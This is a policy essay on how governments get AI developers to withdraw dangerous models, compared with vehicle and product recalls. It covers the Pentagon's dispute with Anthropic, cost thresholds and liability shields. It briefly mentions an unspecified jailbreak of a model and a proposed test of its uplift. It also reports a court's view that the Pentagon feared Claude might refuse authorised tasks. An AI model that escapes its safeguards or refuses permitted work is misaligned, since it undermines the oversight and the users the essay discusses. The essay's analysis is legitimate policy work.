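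In December 2024 NHTSA backed away from the recall. Carmakers had pointed out differences between inflator designs and factories, and the agency decided it needed to investigate further, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall*. NHTSA had requested the recall three years before Sidley wrote about the agency's 2026 order, and by then it had neither ordered it nor dropped the case.

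### An order with nobody to carry it out

NHTSA moved much faster in April 2026 under the same statute. It published an initial decision on another kind of inflator on 2 April, allowed 15 days for comments, and ordered a recall on 29 April. These inflators carried the mark of a Chinese manufacturer, DTN, and repairers had fitted most of them to used cars after earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Final Decision* lists twelve ruptures, which killed ten drivers and severely injured two.

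The evidence was unusually direct. In one case, an autopsy found that an object with the inflator's marking had caused the death. And nobody with much at stake in the United States fought the order. DTN said the inflators might be counterfeit and that it did not sell to the American market. The ARC recall, by contrast, would have cost 13 carmakers money, and they had the engineers and lawyers to contest it.

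Even so, the agency had received its first report in June 2023. Six people had died by the time it opened a formal investigation in October 2025, and four more died before the order.

The order may also achieve little. NHTSA can stop people from selling the inflators, but it does not know who imported them, how many there are or which cars contain them, and it has acknowledged that a traditional recall is unlikely. Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026) reports that another driver died in Dallas in August 2026, in a model of car that had not been involved before.

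### Peloton and the public warning

When a company refuses to recall a product, an agency can also warn users directly. In April 2021 the CPSC urged Peloton to stop selling its Tread+ treadmill and recall it, because the machine had pulled children, pets and objects under its belt. An agency spokesperson told Consumer Reports that Peloton refused. The agency then publicly warned people with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill immediately. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading".

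Less than three weeks later, on 5 May, Peloton recalled the treadmill and offered refunds without having been ordered to. The warning had probably made the machine much harder to sell, and Consumer Reports had removed the treadmill from its ratings. The agency might also have sued, so outsiders cannot tell whether publicity or the prospect of a lawsuit did more to change Peloton's mind.

A government could warn the users of an AI model in the same way, but warning them about a jailbreak is riskier because attackers who read the warning may go looking for it. A warning about a dangerous treadmill lets parents keep their children away from it without creating that risk. A private warning to resellers such as Amazon might work better.

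Peloton never paid a penalty for refusing the request. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023) breaks down the $19.065 million it agreed to pay in January 2023 for other violations. Most of it, $16.025 million, was for reporting the hazard late, the legal maximum for the period. According to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023), the company had more than 150 reports of incidents, including a child's death, before it filed its own report. The agency still penalises late reporting heavily. In August 2026, another treadmill company agreed to pay $16.875 million for it.

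The remaining $3.04 million was for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall, or $80,000 each. Federal law forbids companies to sell a recalled product, whether the agency ordered the recall or the company voluntarily agreed to it. Peloton could have refused the recall without breaking the law, but once it agreed, it could not go back on its decision. Congress could apply the same rule to AI. A developer could still decline a withdrawal request, but if it agreed, it could not restore the model until it had met the agreed conditions.

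### Who starts a recall, and whether it works better

Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, studied whether the government or the manufacturer started recalls at the six largest carmakers between 1980 and 1998. The government tended to start recalls that were larger and less hazardous, and that involved older models and financially weak companies. Manufacturers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls.

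The finding about cost fits the background-threat calculation, in which a company agrees more readily when agreeing costs less. The finding about hazard is more encouraging, because it suggests that carmakers often dealt with the most serious defects themselves. A simple comparison of voluntary and government-initiated recalls would therefore be misleading, since officials are left with the larger and more debatable cases.

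In one model in the researchers' supplementary tables, the share of vehicles repaired had no clear relationship with who had started the recall. The coefficient was 0.104, with a t-statistic of 0.35, below the value of about 2 that researchers usually require. By comparison, the coefficient for high hazard was −0.443, with a t-statistic of −2.15. The repair result does not support the idea that owners respond better when the government is behind a recall, but it is too imprecise to rule out a real difference. The model was also designed to explain who started a recall, not what the government's involvement achieved.

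Timing is harder to study because researchers need to know when a company first learned of a defect. Carmakers must give the American government a chronology with each recall report, which allowed Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) to collect those dates for 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers between 2009 and 2018. Developers file nothing comparable when officials ask them to withdraw a model, so nobody can calculate how long they take or how often they refuse.

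This evidence doesn't show how many companies agree to a request because they fear an order. The best evidence comes from companies that changed their answer once officials took a formal step. USPlabs did so after a letter. The airbag maker Takata agreed to nationwide recalls instead of regional ones under a consent order and the threat of fines, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *What Do the Takata Recalls Really Mean?*. ARC did not change its answer, perhaps because it thought the agency had no power over it. The power to issue orders probably makes requests more effective, but only when the company believes officials can prove their case and will act on it.

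### From recalled products to hosted models

Switching off a hosted model is far easier than recalling a car, because many owners never bring their cars in. Completion rates for car recalls ranged from 52% in 2021 to 72.9% in 2018, NHTSA's recall manager told a conference covered by WardsAuto. Tarn could remove its water-plant model from every user in an evening without the users doing anything. An open-weight model is more like the DTN inflators, because a government can ban further distribution but cannot find the existing copies.

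Danger is harder to prove with AI. A laboratory can detect salmonella with an established test, and a burst airbag inflator leaves metal fragments, but much of the evidence about a jailbreak is in the developer's own logs. The FDA's trouble with reluctant food companies suggests that requiring developers to hand over such evidence within hours might save more time than a larger fine for refusing to withdraw a model.

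ARC's defence would also be weaker if an AI developer used it. A company can reasonably ask whether a few ruptured inflators are isolated failures, because one rupture does not cause others. A jailbreak that works once can spread online, and anyone can then use it against the same model. Clean test results are also less reassuring for a model, because attackers search for a prompt that the testers missed, whereas inflators fail by chance.

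Some of the strongest resistance may come from businesses that have built the model into their own products. ARC could not recall its inflators from other companies' cars, and the carmakers that could argued against it. Tarn could cut off its model without its customers' consent. But a hospital that uses the model would need a replacement the same evening, whereas car owners can usually keep driving until their cars are repaired.

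## Mistaken and politically motivated orders

Recall agencies have mostly erred by acting too slowly. An official who can order an AI model offline could also act too hastily, by misreading the evidence or using safety as a pretext to punish a company. This is the most serious worry about binding powers, because a developer facing criminal penalties will probably obey a mistaken or politically motivated order as quickly as a justified one.

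Informal requests can also be mistaken or politically motivated, and this is harder to detect. An official who phones a developer doesn't have to write down a reason, apply a standard or answer an appeal. Amazon took its warning about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was involved with Mythos because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, but no AI statute gave him a role.

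Anthropic had particular reason to worry about officials' motives, because it was already suing the government over what it saw as political punishment.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade them to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

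According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

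The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, though some had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The company received formal notice on 4 March.

The law that Hegseth cited lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage them. It does not let him forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier. His evidence was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered no evidence in court that it could. On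 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Lin blocked the measures while the California case continued. In the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she found that they were "likely unlawful", including as retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. She made that finding final on 27 August. She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and found significant evidence that the government's security rationale was a pretext. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

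The government won the other case. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second statute, a 2018 law on procurement security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchases during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks that the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

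Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had similarly criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, so concern about future models did not justify skipping a hearing.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at oral argument, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels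 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

### Suspicion about the June order

Lutnick sent his letter on 12 June, less than three months after Lin's finding of likely retaliation and the month after the D.C. Circuit heard arguments. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was hard to tell a safety motive from "an attempt to crush a company it dislikes". The Wall Street Journal's editorial board thought the administration had either overreacted to Amazon's report or used it as a pretext.

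Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, also denied that this was "a personality or political dispute" and accused Anthropic of abandoning its guardrails when they became commercially inconvenient.

Some evidence supports the denials. The NSA checked Amazon's findings before the government acted. Officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month, though OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. In April, White House officials had talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, and Anthropic called the talks productive.

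Other details are harder to explain as a response to the jailbreak. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that there was no reason to take Mythos 5 down even if the jailbreak was real. It also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him by phone that evening that the letter meant Anthropic could not keep the model available.

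If the report is accurate, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to take the model away from Americans as well. That makes the legal basis look like a pretext, but an official who sincerely feared the jailbreak would have wanted the same result, so it doesn't show his motive. A hasty mistake explains the public evidence about as well as a political attack does. Either way, the February dispute gave Anthropic a reason to distrust the request, and would have done so even if the danger had been real.

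### The costs of a needless shutdown

A wrongful shutdown takes a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems. Project Glasswing's partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences before attackers gained similar tools, and that the restriction shortened this head start. Nobody has published an estimate of the damage. It may have been modest, since Woodward and Rogoyski write that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins.

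Allies also lost access. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked the United States to exempt British people and companies, but it refused. An administration official said that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical". That is consistent with a worry about a jailbreak, because a British attacker could use it as easily as anyone else. But the order also risked shutting out Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps test Anthropic's models. A narrow exemption for its staff would have kept more experts looking for flaws without reopening the model to the public.

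The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to look for alternatives. Alex Stamos, who wrote the security professionals' open letter against the controls, said companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and installing open-weight models. He gave no figures, and he was campaigning against the order.

Woodward and Rogoyski explain that switching is hard because two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the cost of building the most advanced models at least doubles each year. They advise smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models in reserve.

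Those reserves are weaker. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had promised to release the weights. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A needless shutdown may therefore push customers towards models that are less useful to defenders and that no government can later withdraw.

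### Weighing a false alarm against a delay

Perez illustrates the two kinds of error with an escalator's stop button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes people walked past without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button for no reason can also injure riders.

The July test suggests how much harm a delay could do with AI. The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so a jailbreak that removed all of a model's safeguards might give attackers the same abilities. Amazon's jailbreak was far narrower and apparently gave users nothing that rival models would not, so a delay would have done little harm. Adam Gleave of the research company FAR.AI told Axios that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market allows.

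Suppose that taking Tarn's water-plant model offline costs the company and its customers $10 million a day, and that leaving it online causes $200 million a day in expected damage if the danger is real. Reviewers need two days to find out whether it is. If officials restore a safe model as soon as the review ends, withdrawing it first costs $20 million. Waiting costs $400 million if the danger is real and nothing if it is not. So withdrawing first is better if the chance that the danger is real is above 20/400, or 5%.

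Now suppose officials take 18 days to restore a model that turns out to be safe, which is about how long Fable 5 was offline. A false alarm then costs $180 million. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the two choices cost the same when

20*p* + 180(1 − *p*) = 400*p*,

which gives a *p* of about 32%. Officials can justify acting on much weaker evidence if they correct their mistakes quickly.

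### Withdraw first, dispute afterwards

Mowshowitz thinks the case against Fable was nonsense and that the White House acted largely out of "ideological pettiness". He still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down when officials asked. This is partly practical advice about dealing with a powerful government, but he also wants it to be normal for developers to withdraw a model on request, at least temporarily, and ask questions later, because a future request may be justified.

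He allows one exception. A company may refuse if the calls make it abundantly clear that officials know there is no jailbreak, and that a model it withdraws voluntarily might never return. This test is hard to apply in 90 minutes, especially for a company that has recently had a dispute like February's.

The main objection to automatic compliance is that officials have less reason to gather evidence if a phone call is enough to take a model offline. With Tarn's numbers and a two-day review, withdrawing the model before the review is worthwhile as long as officials make fewer than nineteen unfounded requests for every sound one. If each mistaken withdrawal lasts 18 days, the limit falls to three. The calculation assumes that mistakes are random, but an official with a grudge would choose which company to target and perhaps time the request for the week of its biggest launch.

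One of Mowshowitz's readers argues in a comment that the administration creates leverage over institutions it dislikes, such as universities and law firms, and then uses it to extract concessions. On that view, a company that withdraws its model at once gives officials something to bargain with.

However, a developer that withdraws a model voluntarily can legally restore it whenever it likes, whereas Anthropic needed the government's permission to do so once Lutnick's letter arrived. A developer could promise to withdraw a model for 48 hours, during which officials must produce their evidence. This would keep most of the speed Mowshowitz wants and limit what officials could gain from a weak claim. The developer would have to announce the time limit in advance, since officials may treat a limit announced during a crisis as defiance.

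### Safeguards and the delay they add

Most safeguards against mistaken or politically motivated orders need not delay justified ones, because they can take effect after the model is offline. The delays below are rough estimates for a hosted model.

| Safeguard | Delay before withdrawal | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | A few hours | Evidence that others can check |
| Outside technical review | Days if it comes first; none if it comes after | A test of whether the danger is real |
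| Automatic expiry | None | Officials must justify continuing |
| Court review after the fact | None | An independent decision, probably weeks or months later |
| Report to the legislature | None | Political scrutiny and pressure to change the law |
| Set conditions for return | Little or none | A limit on what officials can demand |

A written finding justifies the few hours it takes only if it contains specific evidence. The law behind the February designation required Hegseth to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He signed a statement saying so, but Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the Pentagon had considered. The memo was still useful because it gave her a technical claim to test, which turned out to be wrong. If Hegseth had quietly phoned contractors instead, Anthropic would have had much less to show a judge.

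Lin also explains that officials may act before hearing from the company only in a genuine emergency, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money before the government can freeze it. Otherwise they must first give notice, disclose their unclassified evidence and allow a written reply. If courts applied this rule to AI, a jailbreak already spreading online would probably justify an immediate order, with the hearing afterwards.

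An outside review would mainly need to establish how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Mowshowitz proposes taking real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. Testers who don't know where the flaw is would try to exploit it, some using the jailbroken Fable and others using rival models. If the Fable group did no better, the jailbreak would add little. Officials would need trusted testers, because a leak would expose the flaw. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads the think tank CSET, wants regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter. Reviewers who already knew a model could probably run a test like Mowshowitz's much sooner.

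Automatic expiry would have changed the June case. Lutnick's controls applied "until further notice", so Anthropic had to persuade him to lift them. If they had expired after seven days, he would have had to justify renewing them on 19 June, four days after government technical staff had met Anthropic's. But officials could miss the deadline and let a harmful model return, or renew every order out of habit.

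Courts are slower. Anthropic waited 17 days for its preliminary injunction in California, 171 days for the final ruling there and 200 days for the decision in Washington. If it had sued over Fable on Monday 15 June and won an injunction as quickly, the ruling would have come on 2 July, a day after the model returned. Mowshowitz also thinks a lawsuit would have mostly ended the chance of a negotiated settlement. The two Pentagon cases had opposite results, which shows how hard it is to predict whether judges will defer to a national security claim. Court review may deter some abuse and can undo a lasting ban, but it would rarely shorten a shutdown of two or three weeks.

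Reports to the legislature did not stop the February designation either. Hegseth wrote to congressional committees when he issued it, but did not describe any less intrusive measures. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), by late July lawmakers had added a provision to a draft defence bill that would bar the government from designating domestic companies in this way for declining contract terms. The provision might protect other companies in future, but it came too late to prevent Anthropic's dispute.

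Conditions for restoring access matter most if officials want leverage over the developer. In June an official said Fable had to stay offline until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which Anthropic could not do. Lutnick later cited Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future models as a reason for lifting the controls. Such cooperation may be sensible, but it has little to do with whether a particular jailbreak still works. A statute could require officials to name the danger in the order and restore access once the developer has fixed it, leaving any wider demands for separate negotiations.

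Officials could also apply several of these safeguards to a request. After phoning Tarn, the minister could send a written finding within hours, name a reviewer and agree on a date for the model to return unless the review confirms the danger. Tarn would still have no order to appeal, but it would have a record to publish if the minister's reasons turned out to be false.

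## Liability of companies that comply

A developer that withdraws a model because officials asked it to may have to compensate its customers for the outage, even if the officials were right. If the officials had ordered the withdrawal, the developer would probably owe much less. Even a willing company can therefore have a good reason to wait for an order.

### Who could sue

Customers with service guarantees have the most direct claim. Business software contracts often guarantee that the service will be available for a set share of each month, with a credit or refund if it is not. A customer might also claim the cost of a substitute or its lost sales.

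Standard terms remove most of these claims. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service, that providing it would become materially more expensive, or that there is "a risk to or attack on" its services. The company accepts no liability for such a suspension. In other disputes, the terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Customers must arbitrate disputes and cannot join a class action. Large customers can often negotiate better terms.

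The clause about expense could matter in a case like June's. The Commerce Department's letter did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans, so an American customer could argue that no law required Anthropic to suspend service. Anthropic could reply that checking every user's nationality would have made the service much more expensive. If officials had only made a request, Anthropic would have had to rely on the clause about risk, and a customer could argue that a jailbreak endangers other people, not the service.

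A business without a contract with the developer has a much weaker claim. American courts rarely award damages for negligence that causes purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused damages to businesses that lost trade after a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. A clinic that uses a product built on Tarn's model would have more success suing the company that sold it the product. In Terms.Law's *The AI vendor shutdown problem*, the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov warns such sellers that their supplier may not be liable for suspending service, while their own customers can claim breach of contract.

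Shareholders could accuse directors of giving up revenue too easily, but American courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed business decision. Anthropic's directors have more room than most because the company is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance profit against the public interest. Shareholders would have a better case if a company had hidden the risk from them. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the June shutdown in its share prospectus, warned that similar actions could follow, and mentioned "significant reputational harm". Investors who read that would struggle to claim later that Anthropic had hidden the risk.

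Refusing can also alarm investors. Days after the shutdown, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, although the dispute between the two began with the company's contract terms.

### Why an order is a better defence than a request

Contract law has long excused companies that break a promise because they have to obey the government. Many contracts include this protection in a force majeure clause, which lists events outside the parties' control. American law on the sale of goods excuses good-faith compliance with a government order even if the order later proves invalid, and courts often apply a similar principle to services. This principle would have helped Anthropic in June because, according to Harvard Law Review, it was unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

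A government request is less certain than a binding order to excuse a company for breaching a contract. In March 2020 the British government at first only recommended that theatres and some other businesses close because of COVID-19. BCLP's *Force majeure FAQs* (2020), a law firm's guide to English law, warned that businesses that closed without waiting for regulations might not be able to rely on their force majeure clauses. Barristers at 4 Pump Court (2020) suspected that contracts might cover government prohibitions but not official advice.

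An American case from the Vietnam War had the opposite outcome. McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because officials wanted military orders filled first. They mostly asked informally instead of using their formal powers. A jury awarded Eastern more than $20 million, but in 1976 an appeals court overturned the verdict and held that informal requests could excuse the delays just as formal orders could. The contract excused delays caused by government priorities, and the Defense Production Act clearly let officials compel what they were asking for. Tarn would have more trouble relying on the case, because no American law clearly lets officials order its model offline for everyone.

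Suppose Halden, an invented insurer, pays Tarn $450,000 a month for a model that reads claims. Tarn guarantees the model will be available 99.5% of the time. The contract excuses Tarn if a law or binding order stops the service, but Halden may then end the contract after ten days and recover its prepaid fees. Tarn takes the model offline for 20 days because of the water-plant jailbreak, and Halden hires temporary staff for $85,000 a day. Halden is also paying $15,000 a day for a service it isn't getting, so the outage costs it $100,000 a day, or $2 million in total.

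Tarn owes Halden no damages if the minister sent an order, but Halden can claim up to $2 million if the minister phoned and Tarn agreed. Tarn has 15 customers like Halden, so agreeing exposes it to claims of up to $30 million.

This changes the earlier calculation about background threats, in which withdrawing cost Tarn *c* = $50 million and being ordered to do so added *s* = $150 million. Let *l* be the claims that only a voluntary withdrawal brings. Tarn now agrees to a request when

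*p*(*c* + *s*) > *c* + *l*, which means *p* > (*c* + *l*)/(*c* + *s*).

Customers' claims under the contract raise Tarn's cost of agreeing from $50 million to $80 million. Refusing costs it $200 million if an order follows, so Tarn agrees only if it sees more than a 40% chance of an order, up from 25%. At a 30% chance, refusing costs $60 million on average, so the claims lead Tarn to refuse when it would otherwise have agreed.

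Refusal also carries a legal risk, which the formula leaves out. Once officials have described the jailbreak to Tarn, anyone later injured as a result of the jailbreak can argue that Tarn knew about the danger and did nothing.

Tarn and Halden could also fix the problem themselves by adding written government requests to the list of excuses. Tokmakov suggests a compromise for orders, which would also work for requests. The supplier pays no damages for a legal interruption, but fees stop after a set period, and the customer can end the contract if the outage lasts too long. He also recommends defining the service by what it does instead of naming a model, so the supplier has to provide a replacement.

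### Claims and refunds after the June shutdown

Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which cites Forbes. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits to use it (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 redeployed*, 2026). This was less free use than the company had offered at launch (TweakTown, *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*).

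Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued only the US government, not Anthropic. Its complaint claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). If Legion was on Anthropic's standard terms, that right gave it little claim against Anthropic, which may be why it didn't sue the company.

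Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so no judge decided who should bear its losses. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

No customer lawsuit against Anthropic over the outage seems to have surfaced. This is only weak evidence that customers had no complaints, because arbitration is usually private and many losses over eighteen days would have been too small to pursue.

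Anthropic also benefited from withdrawing the models after Lutnick's letter arrived. If it had withdrawn them when officials phoned, it would have had only its own account of the call to show an arbitrator. The letter gave it written proof, and Anthropic could tell customers that evening that it "must" disable the models "to ensure compliance".

### The telephone companies after 2001

The best-known American dispute over liability for informal cooperation began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That October, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries, and to collect records of domestic calls in bulk, without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required. The NSA needed the telephone companies' help to carry out this surveillance.

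Several US carriers helped the government with surveillance. A 2007 Senate intelligence committee report said they regularly received letters stating that the president had authorised the activities and that the Attorney General had determined them to be lawful. One letter, covering less than 60 days, attributed that determination to the president's counsel instead.

Qwest, a telephone carrier, declined to give the government its customers' call records. The lawyer for its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said that Nacchio asked whether officials had a warrant or other legal process, learned that they had none and did not want to seek any, and concluded that helping would break the law. Nacchio later claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts, but he never proved it. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, on which a jury convicted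 him.

The New York Times revealed the surveillance in December 2005. The next month the Electronic Frontier Foundation brought a class action against AT&T. A former technician supported the suit by describing a secret room in the company's San Francisco building where equipment copied internet traffic. More than 40 lawsuits against carriers followed. Federal wiretap law allows damages of at least $10,000 per victim, so a class of one million customers could have claimed $10 billion. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the AT&T case.

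The carriers might have avoided these problems by obtaining a court order or a written certification from the Attorney General that the law required no warrant. The wiretap law already protected companies that had either one. But it was unclear whether the law required a warrant, and an official might hesitate to certify that it did not.

In July 2008, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss a suit against a carrier if the Attorney General certified that the company had received a written request saying that the president had authorised the activity and that it was lawful. The Attorney General did not need to have judged the activity lawful at the time of the request, so even the letters that cited the president's counsel qualified. Judge Walker dismissed most of the cases in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined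 to hear the matter in October 2012.

The carriers spent nearly seven years in court and avoided liability only because Congress changed the law, which ended their customers' claims before any court had decided whether the surveillance was lawful. A developer that receives a request should therefore ask for the legal authority in writing, as Nacchio did, according to his lawyer. But companies also learned from the case that Congress may forgive those that cooperate without asking, so the next company has less reason to check.

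If a model were withdrawn, Halden would notice the outage within minutes and could switch suppliers, whereas AT&T's customers did not know about the secret surveillance for four years. The sums at stake would also probably be smaller, since withdrawing a model does not carry statutory damages of $10,000 per person.

### Shields in existing law

American law has several liability shields for companies that help with a public danger, but none of the four below fits the voluntary withdrawal of an AI model well.

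| Shield | What it covers | What triggers it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Damages and penalties that result from compliance | A rule or order under that Act, even if a court later finds it invalid | Orders under other laws, such as export controls |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Monitoring systems for threats and sharing information about them | Following the law's own procedures | Taking a service offline |
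| PREP Act of 2005 | Losses from the use of vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures | A declaration by the Health Secretary | Wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |
| Communications Decency Act, section 230(c)(2) | Restricting access to material the company considers objectionable | The company's own voluntary decision, in good faith | Federal crimes and intellectual property claims, among others |

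Section 707 gives the broadest protection to a company under orders, but the Commerce Department sent its June letter under export law, and the 2018 export-control statute appears to have no equivalent. The 1977 emergency law protects people who comply with it in good faith. An official who chooses which legal power to use therefore also decides, probably without meaning to, how well the company is protected.

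Section 707 also doesn't commit the government to paying anyone. Two chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the army settled lawsuits by veterans, then asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against the companies, because a defence against lawsuits does not imply that the government will reimburse a company that pays anyway.

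The 2015 information-sharing law would protect, at most, the warning about a jailbreak. It might not have covered Amazon's phone call to the Treasury Secretary, because companies generally have to send threat information through a Department of Homeland Security system. The law also lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it, but only to 30 September 2026, so a company relying on it after that date would first have to check whether Congress had renewed it again.

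The PREP Act combines its liability shield with a compensation fund for people who suffer serious injuries. The fund has been slow and strict, and by mid-2025 it had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims related to COVID-19. Such a fund is therefore a poor substitute for the right to sue unless Congress also gives it money, staff and a workable standard of proof.

Section 230(c)(2) is the only one of the four that protects a company for restricting access on its own initiative, so it might cover a withdrawal made at a government's request, though Congress wrote it for websites that remove indecent or offensive posts. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied it to security software that blocked another company's program, so software can count as "material". In 2019 the same court refused to extend the protection to a company accused of blocking a competitor's software for commercial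 reasons. Tarn would have to persuade a judge that its own model is objectionable material and that withdrawing it under government pressure is still "voluntary".

A closer model is Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a less familiar section on voluntary agreements. It also gives a company a defence against a claim for breach of contract if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out an approved agreement during an emergency. The company must still limit the customer's losses as far as it can. If the leading developers signed such an agreement on dangerous models, Tarn could withdraw its model under the agreement without an order and use this defence against Halden. Officials have to approve the agreement in advance, so it would not have helped on 12 June.

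### Should Congress shield AI withdrawals?

The July print of the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill from Lieu and Moran, contains no liability shield. Information that companies give the Secretary of Homeland Security would be exempt from public-records requests, but the bill does not stop customers from obtaining it in a lawsuit. Developers would have to notify users of an order, which would at least give customers proof that the developer had no choice.

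Ordinary contract law would probably excuse a company that obeyed such an order. A developer that does more than the order requires has less protection. If the Secretary told Tarn to disable one capability and Tarn shut down the whole model because it judged that safer, Halden could argue that most of the outage was Tarn's decision.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about the models. The act would not protect Halden's supplier, because Halden's complaint is about the model being unavailable rather than about an error.

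The main argument for a shield is that the public benefits from a quick withdrawal while one company pays for it. In Tarn's case, removing the $30 million in possible claims would bring the threshold back from 40% to 25% without any stronger threat from officials. The Senate intelligence committee made a similar argument for the telephone companies in 2007, warning that companies might stop cooperating if they had to fight long lawsuits.

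It is less clear how often this fear stops developers from complying. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer could recover little in damages for a suspension, and none of the public accounts of 12 June mentions customer lawsuits as a reason for refusing. Anthropic objected to the evidence. A liability shield would probably matter more to developers with large negotiated contracts, such as those with hospitals, banks and governments.

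A liability shield would also leave Halden, which did nothing wrong, with a $2 million loss and nobody to claim it from. A developer that no longer had to worry about a claim from Halden would have less reason to ask officials for evidence, or to offer them a filter before agreeing to a full shutdown. That would make it easier for officials to make weak requests. A developer might also welcome a request as an excuse to drop an unprofitable model that it had promised to keep running.

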